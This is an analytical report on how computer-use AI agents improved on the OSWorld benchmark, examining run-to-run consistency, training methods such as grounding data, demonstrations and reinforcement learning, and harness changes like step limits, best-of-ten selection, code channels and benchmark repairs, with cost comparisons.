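Two agents that both average 80% can behave very differently. A steady agent solves the same 80 tasks out of 100 every time and always fails the other 20. An erratic agent has an 80% chance of solving each of the 100 tasks. If testers run every task ten times, the steady agent solves 80 tasks on all ten runs, while the erratic one would average only about 11, since 0.8¹⁰ is 0.107. But the erratic agent will probably solve all 100 at least once, so it scores higher on pass@10. The steady agent is usually easier to work with because its user can learn which jobs to give it, whereas the erratic agent's user has to check everything.

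*ComponentBench* (2026) tests how agents handle individual parts of an interface. GPT-5 mini, working from images alone, passed 52.5% of 278 tasks in each of two runs, but 17.3% of the tasks changed outcome between runs, half from pass to fail and half from fail to pass.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency on OSWorld with pass^k, the share of tasks an agent would solve on all of *k* attempts. To estimate it, the researchers ran each task several times, calculated the fraction of possible groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded, and averaged these fractions over the tasks. Over ten runs, Agent S3 with GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% every time.

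The table compares their three-run results with five runs of GPT-6 Astra by Aggarwal and colleagues. The last column is the average raised to the power of the number of runs, which is the share of tasks an agent would be expected to pass in every run if its chance of success were the same on every task. The two columns before it would match for an agent that got the same result on a task in every run.

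| Agent | Runs | Average completion | Solved on every run | Expected if equally erratic on all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 3 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 13.1% |
| Agent S3 with GPT-5 | 3 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 19.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 34.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 5 | 87.2% | 84.0% | 50.4% |

All four are closer to steady than to erratic, and Astra is almost completely steady. It solved 42 of its 50 tasks on all five runs, two on four runs and six on none. Its headline score of 90.8% is higher than the average in the table because it includes partial credit. Some of the six tasks it never solved may have faulty checks, so more attempts wouldn't help. Astra's result is strong evidence that a high score on short tasks can reflect dependable skill. It doesn't show how much steadier agents became during 2026, because the task set and harness differ from those in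 the other rows, and an agent that rarely fails has less room to vary.

The inconsistency between runs could come from randomness in the model's output, but removing that randomness gave mixed results. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made a Qwen model always choose its most probable output, the share of tasks it solved on all three runs fell from 22.2% to 16.6%. The same change raised the share for OpenCUA, another open model, from 12.5% to 18.0%.

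Clearer instructions helped more reliably. The researchers rewrote the tasks to spell out what the checking program looked for, while trying not to give away the solution. GPT-5's average rose from 57.6% to 68.1%, and the share of tasks it solved on all three runs rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. Claude's average rose by about three points, and the share it solved on all three runs rose by six. Part of the apparent inconsistency therefore came from agents making different reasonable guesses about an unclear request. Even with clear instructions, the gap between GPT-5's two scores implies that it solved between about 16% and 32% of the tasks on only one or two of the three runs.

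GPT-5's plans also varied, so the researchers drew up a plan for each task from its earlier runs, revised it once, and had the agent follow it. The share of tasks it completed every time rose again, to 65.1%. The same method did not help Claude. The researchers suspect this is because Claude tends to work in code, and the model reviewing its earlier runs often failed to detect the code's effects.

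Longer workflows leave more room for results to vary between runs. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on professional work across several web-based business programs. On one expense-reimbursement task, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another, while a Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. Doubao scored 0.10 all three times. Qwen's best run matched Claude Opus's top score, so a tester who saw only those two runs would have judged the models equally capable. A single task can't show how common such swings are.

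## What changed inside the models?

The rise on short tasks was too large and too widespread for lenient checks or lucky runs to explain. Some of it came from changes in how developers train the models, but the leading laboratories publish no ablations (tests that remove one ingredient and measure the effect) for their agents. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the data and methods behind the best systems as "closed and proprietary".

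Published ablations come from open models, which anyone can download and train further. The most detailed are in *EvoCUA* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, whose model completed 56.7% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified. Claude Fable 5 scored about 30 points higher, so these ablations are indirect evidence about the strongest agents, which may owe their scores to a different mix of ingredients.

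### Learning where to click

A training example for grounding has a screenshot, a short description of an element, such as "the Save button", and the element's position. These examples take little work to produce because accessibility trees already list elements with their positions. Wang and colleagues extracted 189,000 examples from trees they had recorded on people's computers, and added existing collections. Two of the larger collections cover 10 million and more than 13 million elements, according to *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report* (Jung, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

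The model learns to click by producing text. Given the screenshot and the description, it assigns a probability to every possible reply. Training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to raise the probability *p* of the recorded reply, such as "click(512, 742)". The penalty is −log *p*, which falls from 1.61 to 0.22 as *p* rises from 20% to 80%. This penalty depends on the exact coordinates in the recording, so training also penalizes the model for favoring another point on the same button.

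A model trained on recordings of people's clicks could learn to look for the pointer and ignore the instruction, because the pointer is already on the button at the moment of the click. Wang and colleagues therefore pair each click with the last visibly different screen image from before the mouse began to move.

ScreenSpot-Pro tests grounding on high-resolution screens of professional software. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, scored 39.4%. After OpenCUA's training it scored 55.3%, and the 72-billion-parameter version of OpenCUA scored 60.8%. Wang and colleagues credit the larger set of grounding examples and the size of the models, but the training also included demonstrations of whole tasks, and no ablation separates the effects of the two kinds of data. Image resolution also matters. Qwen2.5-VL accepts images of up to 12.8 million pixels, while the older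 Qwen2-VL was limited to 0.83 million, less than half the pixels in a full-HD screenshot.

The table sets ScreenSpot-Pro scores beside completion rates on OSWorld-Verified. EvoCUA-32B had 50 steps per task and the other models had 100.

| Model | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld-Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 39.4% | 3.9% |
| OpenCUA-Qwen2-7B | 23.7% | 23.1% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 55.3% | 34.8% |
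| OpenCUA-72B | 60.8% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | 57.1% | 41.0% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 49.8% | 56.7% |

Models that were better at grounding (finding elements on the screen) did not reliably finish more tasks. Qwen2.5-VL-32B was much better at grounding than the small OpenCUA model but completed about a sixth as many tasks. Further training turned Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking into EvoCUA-32B and raised its completion rate by almost 16 points, while its grounding score fell by seven.

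However, grounding can be the main obstacle for a model that plans well. In the OSWorld team's July 2025 runs, which Yutori reproduces, OpenAI's o3 completed 23.0% of the tasks on its own and 51.0% when paired with Jedi-7B, a small model trained for grounding. The pairing also changed the harness, so the 28-point gain does not measure the effect of grounding alone, but a gain that large is hard to explain without better grounding.

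### Copying people and stronger models

AgentNet, the dataset behind OpenCUA, contains recordings of people working on their own computers. A background program captured the screen, mouse, keyboard and accessibility tree while annotators used more than 140 applications and 190 websites. Wang and colleagues count 22,625 tasks, and Hu and colleagues count 22,532 trajectories. A single task can produce thousands of mouse movements and key presses, so a program merges them into actions such as typing a sentence or pressing Ctrl+C.

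Wang and colleagues trained a model on only the actions in about 27,000 trajectories, and it completed just 4.4% of OSWorld tasks. Once they added written reasoning to the trajectories, more data helped. A model trained on 7,000 trajectories from Ubuntu completed 9.8% of the tasks, and one trained on 10,000 from Ubuntu and 17,000 from Windows and macOS completed 18.5%. Since OSWorld runs on Ubuntu, experience with one operating system must partly carry over to another.

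AgentNet had the opposite effect when Jung and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, used it to continue training UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model ByteDance had already trained for computer use. The model's OSWorld score fell from 26.3% to between 8% and 10%. The researchers attribute the drop to AgentNet's short tasks, mostly in single programs, and to mistakes in its recordings. The starting model probably matters too, because OpenCUA's training began with general models that could barely use a desktop, while UI-TARS had already learned behavior that new data could disrupt.

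The ProCUA-SFT dataset contains 93,000 trajectories, produced without human demonstrators. Given a desktop stocked with real spreadsheets or presentations, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 proposes a task and a list of yes/no conditions, such as whether the file Q3.xlsx exists. For part of the dataset, the same model checks each condition against the desktop and proposes a new task if one fails. It then attempts the task, and each step becomes a training example. Training on this data raised UI-TARS's score to 45.0%.

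Training on the new data also lowered UI-TARS's score at first. The model scored 11.7% early in the run and needed about 700 steps to return to its original level. Training on the smaller AgentNet stopped after about 750 steps, and at that point the comparison is roughly 27% with the new data against 8% to 10% with AgentNet. The rest of the improvement with the new data took some 4,000 more steps.

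Some of ProCUA-SFT's success may come from its similarity to the test. Nearly half of the labelled trajectories use LibreOffice, and some start from desktops set up for OSWorld. The method also depends on having a better agent to copy, in this case Kimi K2.5, which scored 63.3% on OSWorld-Verified. Copying can explain how small open models caught up, but not how the first strong agent learned.

Jung and colleagues also tested which kind of variety matters. With about 700 training steps, an unselected sample of the trajectories gave 27.3%, a sample balanced across combinations of programs gave 30.9%, and one balanced across types of action gave 24.9%. The 3.6-point gain from balancing across programs is about 13 tasks. Chance could account for much of that gain, because two verified runs of UI-TARS-1.5-7B had a standard deviation of 2.2 points.

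Tutorial videos are another source of demonstrations, although they don't record what the presenter clicked or typed. *VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained one model to detect when an action happens on screen and another to work out its details, such as the position of a click. The two models recovered 1.52 million steps from 39,000 YouTube videos. The researchers then trained three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on none, half and all of this material, followed by the same human demonstrations. The versions completed 9.3%, 13.3% and 15.7% of OSWorld-Verified tasks, respectively.

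The videos helped even though many of the labels were wrong. On 23 hours of test recordings, the detector found about 70% of the actions. When people checked 500 recovered actions, the details were right for 71% of clicks but only 36% of key presses. Rough data seems good enough for early training if cleaner data follows. *WebSTAR* (2025) instead filters out noise before training, by scoring each step of an agent's trajectory and removing the weak ones.

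Small datasets can also have large effects. *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (2025) describes a model trained on 312 trajectories of people doing tasks, to which a stronger model had added alternative actions. The trained model scored 141% higher than the original, a much larger gain than the human trajectories alone produced. With so few examples, the training more likely brought out skills the model already had than taught it new ones.

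### Writing down reasons before acting

Recordings of people using computers contain their actions but not their reasoning. Wang and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write the missing reasoning. For each step, they used one prompt to have Claude compare the screenshots from before and after and judge whether the action was correct. They used a second prompt to generate the reasoning that would lead to the action, including what has changed, what to remember and what to do next. The training skips steps that Claude judged wrong, but the reasoning for later steps can refer back to them, so the training data includes examples of noticing a mistake.

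In an ablation, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 11.5% on OSWorld with an earlier, shorter form of reasoning and 15.3% with the fuller form. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model became better at correcting itself, but the test measured only completed tasks.

They also varied how much reasoning each training example contained. Some examples had only a one-line statement of the action, some added a thought, and others also described the screen. A model trained on this mixture scored 18.5%, compared with 13.1% for one trained only on examples with a thought and an action. When tested with different amounts of reasoning, the mixture-trained model scored 16.9% with only the one-line statement, 18.5% with a thought added, and 17.6% with a screen description as well. Most of the gain therefore came from training on varied reasoning, and the model kept much of it even when it wrote only one line. Long screen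 descriptions seem to distract the model with irrelevant details.

These reasons were written after the fact. Xue, Peng and colleagues likewise generate reasoning for actions that are already known. This training can teach a model to write a plausible reason before a good action, but the person who made the recording may have had a different reason.

### Practising in virtual machines

*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) notes that models trained on demonstrations often struggle when small errors build up over a long task. Reinforcement learning lets a model learn from its own attempts instead. For the slide task described earlier, the harness would start several identical virtual machines with the twelve-slide deck open, and the model would make one attempt in each. After each attempt, a program would inspect the saved file and assign a reward,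 such as 1 if it contains the correct fourteen slides and 0 otherwise.

The next step is to turn the rewards into an update. A common method compares each attempt with the others in its group:

*Aᵢ* = (*Rᵢ* − mean of *R*) / standard deviation of *R*

Here *Rᵢ* is the reward for attempt *i*, and *Aᵢ* is its advantage. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. The cycle then repeats with new attempts. The recorded solution no longer matters, so the model can learn a keyboard shortcut that no demonstrator used.

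Rare rewards make this training inefficient. If a model has a 2% chance of completing a task, all eight attempts in a group will fail about 85% of the time. The rewards are then identical, so the model learns nothing from the group, although each attempt may have taken dozens of model calls and several minutes on a virtual machine. ARPO, a 2025 method, stores earlier successes and adds one to a group in which every new attempt has failed. Even when a group includes a success, each attempt gets only one reward, which does not show which of 40 clicks mattered.

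Xue, Peng and colleagues built a system that can run more than 100,000 virtual machines at once, and their experiments used over a million hours of AI chip time. *PRO-CUA* (2026) relies less on slow virtual machines. It collects screens from the agent's attempts and has another model grade several possible actions for each screen, so the agent can also learn from failed attempts. On three web tests, this method worked better than training the agent to copy successful attempts.

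Every task also needs a checker. For EvoCUA, a language model writes each task together with a program that checks the result, runs the program in a virtual machine, and revises it if it fails. The researchers then have an agent try the task, compare the checker's verdicts with those of a separate judging model, and inspect large disagreements by hand. They also remove tasks that resemble OSWorld's. Real desktops rarely provide a reliable signal that a task is finished, so this kind of practice favours tasks whose results a program can verify. OSWorld also scores its tasks by checking results with a program.

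### How much did practice add?

Xue, Peng and colleagues measured the gain from each stage of EvoCUA's training on two starting models. The figures are percentage points on OSWorld-Verified.

| Stage added | Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | OpenCUA-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Fuller set of mouse and keyboard actions | +4.84 | – |
| Short initial training on examples | +2.62 | +2.14 |
| Training on the model's own successes | +3.13 | +3.69 |
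| Training on pairs of good and bad actions | +3.21 | +3.02 |
| Another round of the previous two stages | +1.90 | +1.82 |

Expanding the set of actions produced the largest single gain. It let the model hold down a key such as Shift while clicking, which some spreadsheet tasks require. OpenCUA's format already allowed this, which is why its entry is a dash. The three stages based on the model's own attempts added about eight points in both cases, though each figure depends on the order in which the researchers added the stages.

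The good and bad actions come from comparing a failed attempt with a successful one and finding the first step where they part. The training then uses direct preference optimization, which makes the model favour the good action over the bad one relative to an earlier copy of itself:

Loss = −log σ(β [log(π(*w*)/π₀(*w*)) − log(π(*l*)/π₀(*l*))])

Here *w* is the better response and *l* the worse, π is the probability the current model assigns to a response, and π₀ is the probability the earlier copy assigns to it. β scales the difference, and the function σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. Other pairs train the model to stop and reconsider just after a mistake.

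Adding training data brought diminishing returns. In an experiment that used only successful attempts, 20,000 samples raised OpenCUA-72B's score by 2.61 points, 226,000 by 6.79, and a million by 8.12. The model also declared tasks finished too early when the training mix contained too many examples of successful endings, and failed to stop when it contained too few.

The model in this experiment, like EvoCUA in the table, learned from stored attempts rather than the live cycle described above, in which every update changes the next attempts. Xue, Peng and colleagues tried the live version only briefly and report rising rewards but no benchmark score. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes live training of a much larger model, whose smoothed score rose from about 0.49 to 0.64. That score was measured on the training tasks, so it shows that practice helped on those tasks but not how far the skill carried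 over to new ones.

ByteDance's original 72-billion-parameter UI-TARS model completed 27.1% of OSWorld-Verified tasks with 100 steps, while UI-TARS-2, which ByteDance trained with reinforcement learning on whole tasks, completed 53.1%. Other things also changed between the two models, so reinforcement learning can account for only part of the 26-point gain.

### Did better general models matter more?

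Yutori's copy of the official leaderboard labels models as general or specialised. The table shows the best general and best specialised results dated to the same month, excluding results that used frameworks or separate channels for code.

| Month of verified run | General | Specialised |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, 43.9% (50 steps) | OpenCUA-32B, 34.8% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 62.9% | DeepMiner-Mano-72B, 53.9% |
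| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 72.1% | GUI-Owl-1.5 32B, 55.4% (50 steps) |
| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6, 73.1% | Holo3-35B-A3B, 80.4% |

General models led until Holo3, a specialised model with only about 35 billion parameters, overtook them, which suggests that specialised training can make up for a good deal of size. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 narrowly put general models back in front in July, with 80.7%, and Claude Fable 5 widened their lead in August. But the labels don't reliably show how a model was trained. The leaderboard counts EvoCUA as general, even though its developers did a lot to specialise it.

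EvoCUA's training method raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model from 30.6% to 46.1% and the 32-billion-parameter version from 41.0% to 56.7%. Both gained between 15 and 16 points, so specialised training did not make up for a weaker starting model, and the smaller model stayed about ten points behind. The training method also mattered. Step-GUI-8B, built from the same 8-billion-parameter model, scored 40.2%, about six points below EvoCUA's version.

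Moving to a newer generation of starting model brought an even larger gain. Qwen2.5-VL-32B completed 3.9% of OSWorld-Verified tasks, while Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, with the same number of parameters, completed 41.0% before EvoCUA's developers trained it further. That 37-point gain is more than twice what their training added. General intelligence may not account for the whole gain, because Alibaba may have trained the newer model on computer-use data.

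Specialising a model for computer use can also weaken its other abilities. EvoCUA-32B's score on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with images, fell from 78.1% to 68.1%. Xue, Peng and colleagues attribute the drop to the general data they mixed in, which lacked the written reasoning that the base model, Qwen3-VL, had been trained to produce. The score fell by only about 1.5 points when they trained OpenCUA-72B, which was a better match for the data.

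Developers increasingly combine general training with computer-use training. OpenCUA-7B's training data was 60% general material, and NVIDIA used part of ProCUA-SFT to train Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, a general model. Anthropic and OpenAI probably mix their data similarly. If so, a new Claude or GPT model could score higher on OSWorld because of better reasoning, more computer-use practice or both, and outsiders can't tell which without ablations that the companies don't publish.

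## How much of the gain came from outside the model?

Changes outside the model are easier to study than training, because researchers can keep the same model and change only the software around it. Between 2024 and 2026, developers gave agents more steps, ran several attempts and submitted the best one, and let agents write code instead of clicking. The OSWorld team also fixed problems in its benchmark. Each of these changes can raise a score even if the model hasn't improved.

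### More steps

Anthropic's two scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, usually given as 14.9% and 22%, come from runs that differed only in the number of steps allowed. The leaderboard that Yutori reproduces has more comparisons like this, because the OSWorld team ran many agents under several step limits.

| Agent | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 3.0% | – | 3.9% |
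| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 24.5% | 27.3% | 27.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.1% | 35.8% | 35.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.2% | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 58.1% | 62.9% |
| Agent S2.5 with o3 (framework) | 39.0% | 54.2% | 56.0% |

Most of the gain comes between 15 and 50 steps, even though the median task requires only six actions, because agents rarely take the shortest route. *OSWorld-Human* compared 16 agents with routes worked out by people and found that even the highest-scoring ones took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary. Sonnet 4's lower score at 100 steps is probably due to chance, since each of its scores comes from a single run.

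Extra steps help only if the agent does something useful with them. They raised Sonnet 4.5's score by 20 points and Qwen2.5-VL-32B's by less than one. A later draft of *OSWorld-Human* describes GTA1, a framework running OpenAI's o3, trying to open a folder in the code editor VS Code. The planning model correctly chose the blue "Open" button, but the grounding model kept giving the wrong coordinates, and the attempt failed after 100 steps. Similar repetition appeared in 23% of GTA1's failures.

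GPT-5.5 completed about 14% of the long workflows in *OSWorld 2.0* whether it was allowed 150, 300 or 500 steps. It averaged only 95 steps under the 500-step limit, so it usually stopped well before any of the limits. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 steps when it took one action at a time, so a 150-step limit would presumably have cut off much of its work.

### Several attempts, one submission

Agent S3 reached the human baseline in December 2025 by making ten attempts at each task. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes how it chooses which attempt to submit.

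The harness starts ten virtual machines in the same state, and the agent attempts the task separately on each. Another model then reviews every attempt one action at a time. For a click, it receives a screenshot from before the click, with the pointer's target marked, and one from three seconds after, with an enlarged view of the area around the pointer. It writes a short fact about what changed, for example that the box was still open after a click on "Save". These facts and the attempt's first and last screenshots form a "behavior narrative". A judging model reads all ten narratives together and answers a multiple-choice question about which attempt was best.

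This raised GPT-5's score from an average of 62.6% to 69.9%. GPT-5 Mini gained more, going from 49.8% to 60.2%. The 72.6% score that passed the human baseline came from five attempts by GPT-5 and five by Claude Opus 4.5.

The score depends heavily on how the judge chooses among attempts. When the judge rated each of GPT-5 Mini's ten attempts separately and the highest-rated one was used, the score was 50.4%, barely above the average attempt. Comparing the attempts side by side gave 56.0% using only screenshots and 60.2% using the narratives. With GPT-5's ten attempts, perfect choices would have given about 79%, so the judge captured about 43% of the possible gain.

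On 159 tasks, some of the ten attempts succeeded and others failed. The judge picked a successful attempt on 78.4% of these tasks, according to OSWorld's checking programs. After inspecting the 35 tasks it had apparently got wrong, the researchers put its accuracy at 92.8%, because the programs had marked some successful attempts as failures. That figure may be too high, since checking just the rejected choices could only raise it.

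Outside a test, the method works only on tasks that an agent can safely repeat. Ten agents can each edit their own copy of a spreadsheet, but if they share an email account, they may send the same message ten times. The method also explains little about the 2026 scores, because both the 90.2% record and Claude Fable 5's 86.0% come from single attempts.

### Code in place of clicks

An agent can do the earlier spreadsheet task, filling each blank cell in B1:E30 with the value above it, with clicks or with a script. With mouse and keyboard, it could drag from a filled cell to the last blank one beneath it, press Ctrl+D to copy the value down, and repeat this for every gap. Twenty gaps would take about forty actions, plus some scrolling. A drag that ended one row too low would overwrite a real value.

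The agent could instead write a short script. The file name here is invented:

```python
from openpyxl import load_workbook

book = load_workbook("sales.xlsx")
sheet = book.active
for row in range(2, 31):
    for col in range(2, 6):          # columns B to E
        if sheet.cell(row, col).value is None:
            sheet.cell(row, col).value = sheet.cell(row - 1, col).value
book.save("sales.xlsx")
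```

The loop works from top to bottom, so it fills consecutive blanks correctly, and the number of gaps makes no difference. The agent still has to look at the screen to identify the file the user means. It also has to account for the old version open in LibreOffice, because saving from that window could restore the blanks. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues saw failures of this kind, in which the agent did not recognise changes made by its own coding component and overwrote them.

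*CoAct-1* (2025) describes a framework built around this choice. A model called the Orchestrator splits the task into parts and assigns each to either a Programmer, which writes code and reads the output over several rounds, or a GUI Operator, which uses the mouse and keyboard. The framework scored 59.9% on OSWorld-Verified with 100 steps, while Operator's model, one of the three it uses, scored 30.5% alone. But the framework also uses o3, so better planning could explain much of the difference. Agent S2.5, which also ran o3 but had no separate channel for code, scored 56.0%, only about four points lower than CoAct-1.

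Agent S3 provides a cleaner comparison. It started as its predecessor, Agent S2, in which one model managed another, with the manager removed. With GPT-5, this version scored 57.9%. Adding a coding component raised the score by 4.7 points, to 62.6%.

OSWorld-MCP (2025) lets agents call ready-made functions as well as use the graphical interface. With a limit of 15 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 35.3%, about four points above its OSWorld-Verified score with the same limit. The comparison is loose because different teams ran the two tests, but it gives a similar figure. Code or tools seem to have added about four or five points in 2025, on a test where nearly half the tasks need little or no use of the graphical interface.

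Batching actions also saves steps, though how many depends on the program. *OSWorld-Human* found that people needed an average of 13.2 actions for tasks in LibreOffice Calc but could group them into 4.5 sets, each based on a single view of the screen. In Chrome, where a click often opens a new page, an average of 5.8 actions became 4.3 sets.

*OSWorld 2.0* ran two models with and without batching:

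| Model | Actions | Binary completion | Partial score | Steps | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Single | 18.5% | 49.3% | 190.5 | $76.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Batched | 20.6% | 54.8% | 103 | $72.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Single | 13.9% | 49.1% | 318.4 | $35.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Batched | 18.2% | 48.9% | 160.7 | $33.6 |

Batching cut the number of steps roughly in half but the cost by only 5% to 6%. The gains in binary completion were about two more workflows for Opus 4.8 and four or five for Opus 4.7, few enough that luck could have played a large part.

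### Repairs to the test

About ten people spent two months on the 2025 repairs and dealt with more than 300 reported problems, according to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). Some fixes gave credit for correct work that the old checks had failed. For instance, when an agent had to double-space two paragraphs, the new check accepted the result whether or not the blank line between them was also double-spaced. Other problems arose because websites had blocked automated visitors or changed their layout. XLANG Lab says it mainly changed the checking programs and left instructions alone where it could, but Epoch AI found that the update affected most of the instructions.

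Measuring the effect of the repairs would require running the same agent on both versions under identical conditions. The closest substitute is to compare older scores with the OSWorld team's later runs. Most of the original scores below come from the later draft of *OSWorld-Human*, but Operator's comes from OpenAI.

| Agent | Step budget | Original test | Repaired test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
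| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 28% | 35.6% | +7.6 |
| Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 | 50 | 41.4% | 45.8% | +4.4 |
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 50 | 24.6% | 25.8% | +1.2 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100 | 26.9% | 27.4% | +0.5 |
| Operator's model | not stated; 100 on the repaired test | 38.1% | 30.5% | −7.6 |

The differences average about one point, but they range from a gain of 7.6 to a loss of 7.6. Different harnesses and machines must account for some of these differences, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the repairs, but it makes a very large general boost from them unlikely.

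The repairs should also have helped strong agents more than weak ones, because weak agents would have failed most of the broken tasks even after they were fixed. Suppose 10% of the tasks were impossible to pass and the repairs fixed them all. An agent that can do 12% of workable tasks would gain about one point, and an agent that can do 86% would gain almost nine. The repairs may therefore have added several points to the scores of the best 2026 agents, though they would have added almost nothing to the scores of 2024 agents.

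### What did the gains cost?

The first version of *OSWorld-Human* timed Agent S2 with GPT-4.1 on 37 tasks. Changing the line spacing of two paragraphs took the agent 12 minutes, while a typical user would need less than 30 seconds. Creating a user account with access to only one folder took 50 steps and more than 40 minutes. In the later version, GTA1 needed 54 steps for the same task and took almost twice as long, because at every step o3 generated four possible actions and a judge chose one.

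Late steps could take three times as long as early ones. The harness sent the model the whole history each time, so the prompt kept growing. If each step adds *c* tokens to the history and the model rereads all of it, a run of *n* steps processes

*c* + 2*c* + … + *nc* = *cn*(*n* + 1)/2

tokens. That is 120*c* for 15 steps and 5,050*c* for 100 steps, or about 42 times as many tokens for fewer than seven times as many steps. Keeping only the latest few screenshots avoids most of this growth but leaves the agent with less to go on. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents* (2026) therefore treats the number of past screenshots, from none to eight, as a setting separate from the step budget.

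GTA1's cost is uncertain. The later draft of *OSWorld-Human* gives an average of $2.43 per task, but multiplying its token counts by its prices gives about $307 for the 39 tasks it tested, or $7.87 each.

On short tasks, newer frameworks are faster. With GPT-5 in both, Agent S3 made 35 model calls per task where Agent S2 made 74. Its average time fell from 39 minutes to 15, and it scored 13.8 points higher. A single attempt cost $0.72. Making ten attempts and having a judge choose among them added 7.3 points, but cost about ten times as much (between about $7.30 and $8.30, depending on whether the published price of the narratives covers one attempt or all ten). The wait was less than ten times as long because the attempts can run in parallel. Even a single attempt was slow, with a median of about ten minutes, while people finished half of the original OSWorld tasks in less than two.

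The best agents have become more expensive on long workflows. The last column below divides the cost of an attempt by the completion rate, using results from *OSWorld 2.0*.

| Model | Cost per attempt | Binary completion | Cost per completed workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | $72.4 | 20.6% | $351 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batched | $33.6 | 18.2% | $185 |
| GPT-5.5, batched | $25.5 | 13.0% | $196 |
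| Claude Sonnet 4.6, single actions | $22.3 | 8.3% | $269 |
| MiniMax M3, single actions | $2.4 | 4.6% | $52 |

Opus 4.8 cost more than twice as much per attempt as Opus 4.7 and scored about two points higher. MiniMax M3 is cheap to run, but a user would have to check 22 finished attempts on average to find one that worked, and the workflows it completes are probably among the easier ones. Whether newer agents are cheaper therefore depends on the task. Tasks that agents could already do in early 2025 now take less time, but the hardest tasks they can now complete cost far more than short tasks ever did.

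### Can the gains be divided up?

The table lists some of the largest measured gains on OSWorld-Verified, all with a limit of 100 steps except where the limit itself changed. Pointer Agent is a framework that includes a separate channel for code.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 steps to 100 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 62.9% | 20.0 |
| Agent S2.5 added | o3 | 23.0% | 56.0% | 33.0 |
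| Pointer Agent added | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% | 81.5% | 9.4 |
| Coding component added | GPT-5, framework without a manager | 57.9% | 62.6% | 4.7 |
| Best of ten attempts | Agent S3 with GPT-5 | 62.6% | 69.9% | 7.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Fable 5 | No framework or code channel | 35.6% | 86.0% | 50.4 |

These gains add up to about 125 points, but the best score rose by only 78, from 12.24% to 90.2%. The gains overlap because different changes can fix the same failure. For example, a better model may succeed on the first attempt, and a script may make extra steps unnecessary.

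Some changes also strengthen each other. Two Claude models with two step limits show this in a small way:

| | 15 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.1% | 35.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 62.9% |

The score rises by 35.8 points from the top left to the bottom right. Changing only the steps adds 8.5 points, and changing only the model adds 15.8. The remaining 11.5 points appear only when both change, because the newer model makes better use of the extra steps. In general, if *S*(*m*, *h*) is the score of model *m* in harness *h*, this interaction is

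*I* = *S*(new, new) − *S*(new, old) − *S*(old, new) + *S*(old, old)

No fact about the agents determines how to divide *I* between the steps and the model. The steps account for 24% of the rise if they increase first and 56% if the model improves first. Averaging the two orders gives 40%, but only by convention.

Frameworks, by contrast, add more to weaker models. Agent S2.5 added 33 points to o3, which was poor at finding elements on the screen and got a better grounder from the framework. Pointer Agent added 9.4 points to Sonnet 4.6, which could already click accurately. Parts of a framework can even lower a newer model's score. Removing the manager from Agent S2 raised GPT-5's score by 9.1 points, and Agent S2's developers suggest that current models can keep track of a short plan without one.

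The line between gains from inside and outside the model isn't always clear. For example, teaching EvoCUA to hold down a key while clicking required changing both the model and its harness.

Nearly all of the rise still required better models, though a substantial part of it also required more steps. Fable 5 scored 86.0% in a single attempt without a framework or a separate channel for code, so of the four outside sources, only the larger step budget and the repairs could have contributed directly to its score. In April 2024, the best agent working from screenshots alone scored 5.80% with 15 steps. Judging by Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which was about as weak, raising the limit to 100 steps would have added about a point, and the repairs would probably have added less. But the newer models also depend on the larger budget. Sonnet 4.5 lost almost a third of its score when the limit fell from 100 steps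 to 15.

A better-controlled experiment would test old and new models with both old and new harnesses on one frozen set of tasks. It could run Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Sonnet 4.5 and Fable 5 with limits of 15 and 100 steps, each with and without a coding component. About 325 tasks would remain after excluding those that depend on live websites. Running each of the 16 combinations five times per task would take about 26,000 attempts. That would cost about $19,000 at Agent S3's price per attempt, though the larger models would probably cost more.

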